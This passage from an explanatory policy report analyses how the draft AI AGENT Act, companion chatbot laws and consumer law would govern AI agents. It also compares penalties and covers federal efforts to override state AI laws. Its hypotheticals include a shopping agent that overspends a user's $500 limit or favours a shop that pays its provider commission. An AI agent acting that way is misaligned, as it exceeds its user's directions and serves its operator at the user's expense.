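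The duty would be owed to users, not to the people their agents contact. The bill might help Maria, but it would do little for the receptionist, since a perfectly loyal agent might bargain even harder with the garage.

### What loyalty would add for the shopper and the companion

The shopper would gain the most. Existing law prohibits deceiving the user, but an agent can serve its user badly without lying. It might choose a decent laptop from a shop that pays its provider a commission when a better one was available for the same price. A duty of loyalty would forbid that. The duty of care might also cover agents that accept the first reasonable offer, as the models in the Microsoft marketplace experiment tended to do, because a prudent person usually compares a few laptops before buying one.

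Ordering a $620 laptop against a $500 limit would breach the duty to follow directions, and the log would prove it. The user in Ohio would still have no clear way to recover the $120, because the bill does not specify who bears the loss. The user might have a stronger negligence or contract claim against the provider, since a court could treat a breach of the federal duty as evidence of poor care.

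The duties would also depend on which sites a shopping agent uses. The draft bill defines a custodial user agent as one that a user authorises to interact with a large platform. An agent that shops on Amazon would qualify, and its duties could arguably still apply when it uses a small shop's website. An agent that used only small shops would have no duties under the bill.

The bill would matter for the companion app once the app used its tools on a large platform, for example to order gifts from a major retailer. The operator could not then use what the user said on lonely evenings to time purchase suggestions, because that would be behavioural profiling. No US chatbot law in force clearly prohibits this for adults. The duty would not obviously apply to the conversation itself, since the draft refers to managing a user's interactions, purchases, accounts and content.

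Loyalty is also harder to define for a companion. Suppose a lonely user instructs the app to spend $300 a month on gifts for its own character. Buying the gifts would follow the user's directions, but it would benefit the app's operator and might foreseeably harm the user. Under the draft, either problem is enough for a breach, and the user cannot consent to it, so the app would have to refuse. Some people will see this refusal as the whole point of a fiduciary duty, and others as a federal rule on how adults may spend their money. The argument for refusal is stronger than the argument for a general spending limit, because the company that profits from the gifts also wrote the character that the user wants to please.

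Davis Wright Tremaine expects the data rules to strain businesses based on advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions. Free agents might become rarer or worse, which would hurt people who can't pay. But a free shopping agent whose provider sells influence over purchases may cost its users more than a subscription would.

### Penalties and lawsuits

A right is worth more if the person harmed can enforce it. The laws differ greatly on this.

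| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty or remedy | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Yes |
| New York companion law | State attorney general | $15,000 a day | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | National authorities and the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No, but anyone can complain |
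| EU product liability | Courts | Full compensation for covered damage | Yes |
| UK consumer law | CMA and other authorities | 10% of worldwide turnover, and redress | In some cases |
| FTC Act | FTC | Mostly orders for a first offence | No |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | FTC | Fines that count each affected user as a violation | The June draft relies on FTC enforcement |

SB 243 lets "a person" injured by a violation sue, even if that person is not a user. The companion user's sister could therefore sue if she was harmed because the app failed to tell her it was an AI, but she would have to persuade a court that the disclosure duty covered her.

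Under its general powers, the FTC can order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice and impose conditions, but it normally can't fine the company for a first offense. The AI AGENT Act would treat a breach as a violation of an FTC rule, which can bring fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. If each user counts as a separate violation, a breach affecting 10,000 users could in theory cost over $500 million. Courts would rarely impose anything near that, but the threat would give providers a reason to settle.

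Actual penalties in Britain can fall far below the maximum. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA, which can now fine companies without going to court first, imposed £11.8 million in fines, ordered £2.3 million in redress and settled seven cases between April and mid-October 2026. It had opened 20 investigations, including one into Microsoft, in the 18 months since the regime began. These sums are small for a large technology company, so the CMA's talks with Meta before a launch may protect more people than a fine would afterwards.

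Private lawsuits work better for large harms than for small ones. They have already put pressure on companion chatbot companies, because a child's death leads to a large claim that lawyers will take on. Claims over an agent that overspends by $120 or makes a rude phone call are worth bringing only as class actions, and many companies' terms require customers to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. Those terms don't bind people who never accepted them, but their losses are usually small too.

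### Federal efforts to override state laws

Most American chatbot protections are state laws, and the Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The order cannot cancel a state statute, because only Congress or a court can.

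In March 2026 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. According to Roll Call (2026), it would carry out the president's call for one federal law in place of state rules. It would also impose a duty of care on AI developers and phase out online platforms' legal protection for what their users post. Blackburn had criticised other Republicans' proposals to limit state regulation without a federal law to replace it.

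States have carried on regardless, as California's SB 1119 and Colorado's draft rules show.

How an override would affect the four example agents depends on how Congress defined the laws it displaced. The 2025 order says the proposed federal law should leave state child safety laws in place. If Congress did that, the safeguards for a sixteen-year-old companion user would probably survive, but New York's reminders and crisis protocol for a sixty-year-old might not.

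The shopper and the correspondent would lose less, because they depend mainly on contract, negligence and consumer law, which apply to everyone. AB 316 is harder to classify. It is an AI law in that it applies only to defendants who developed, modified or used AI, but it only keeps them under the same rules of fault as anyone else. If an override removed it, a company in California could again try to argue in court that its agent had acted on its own.
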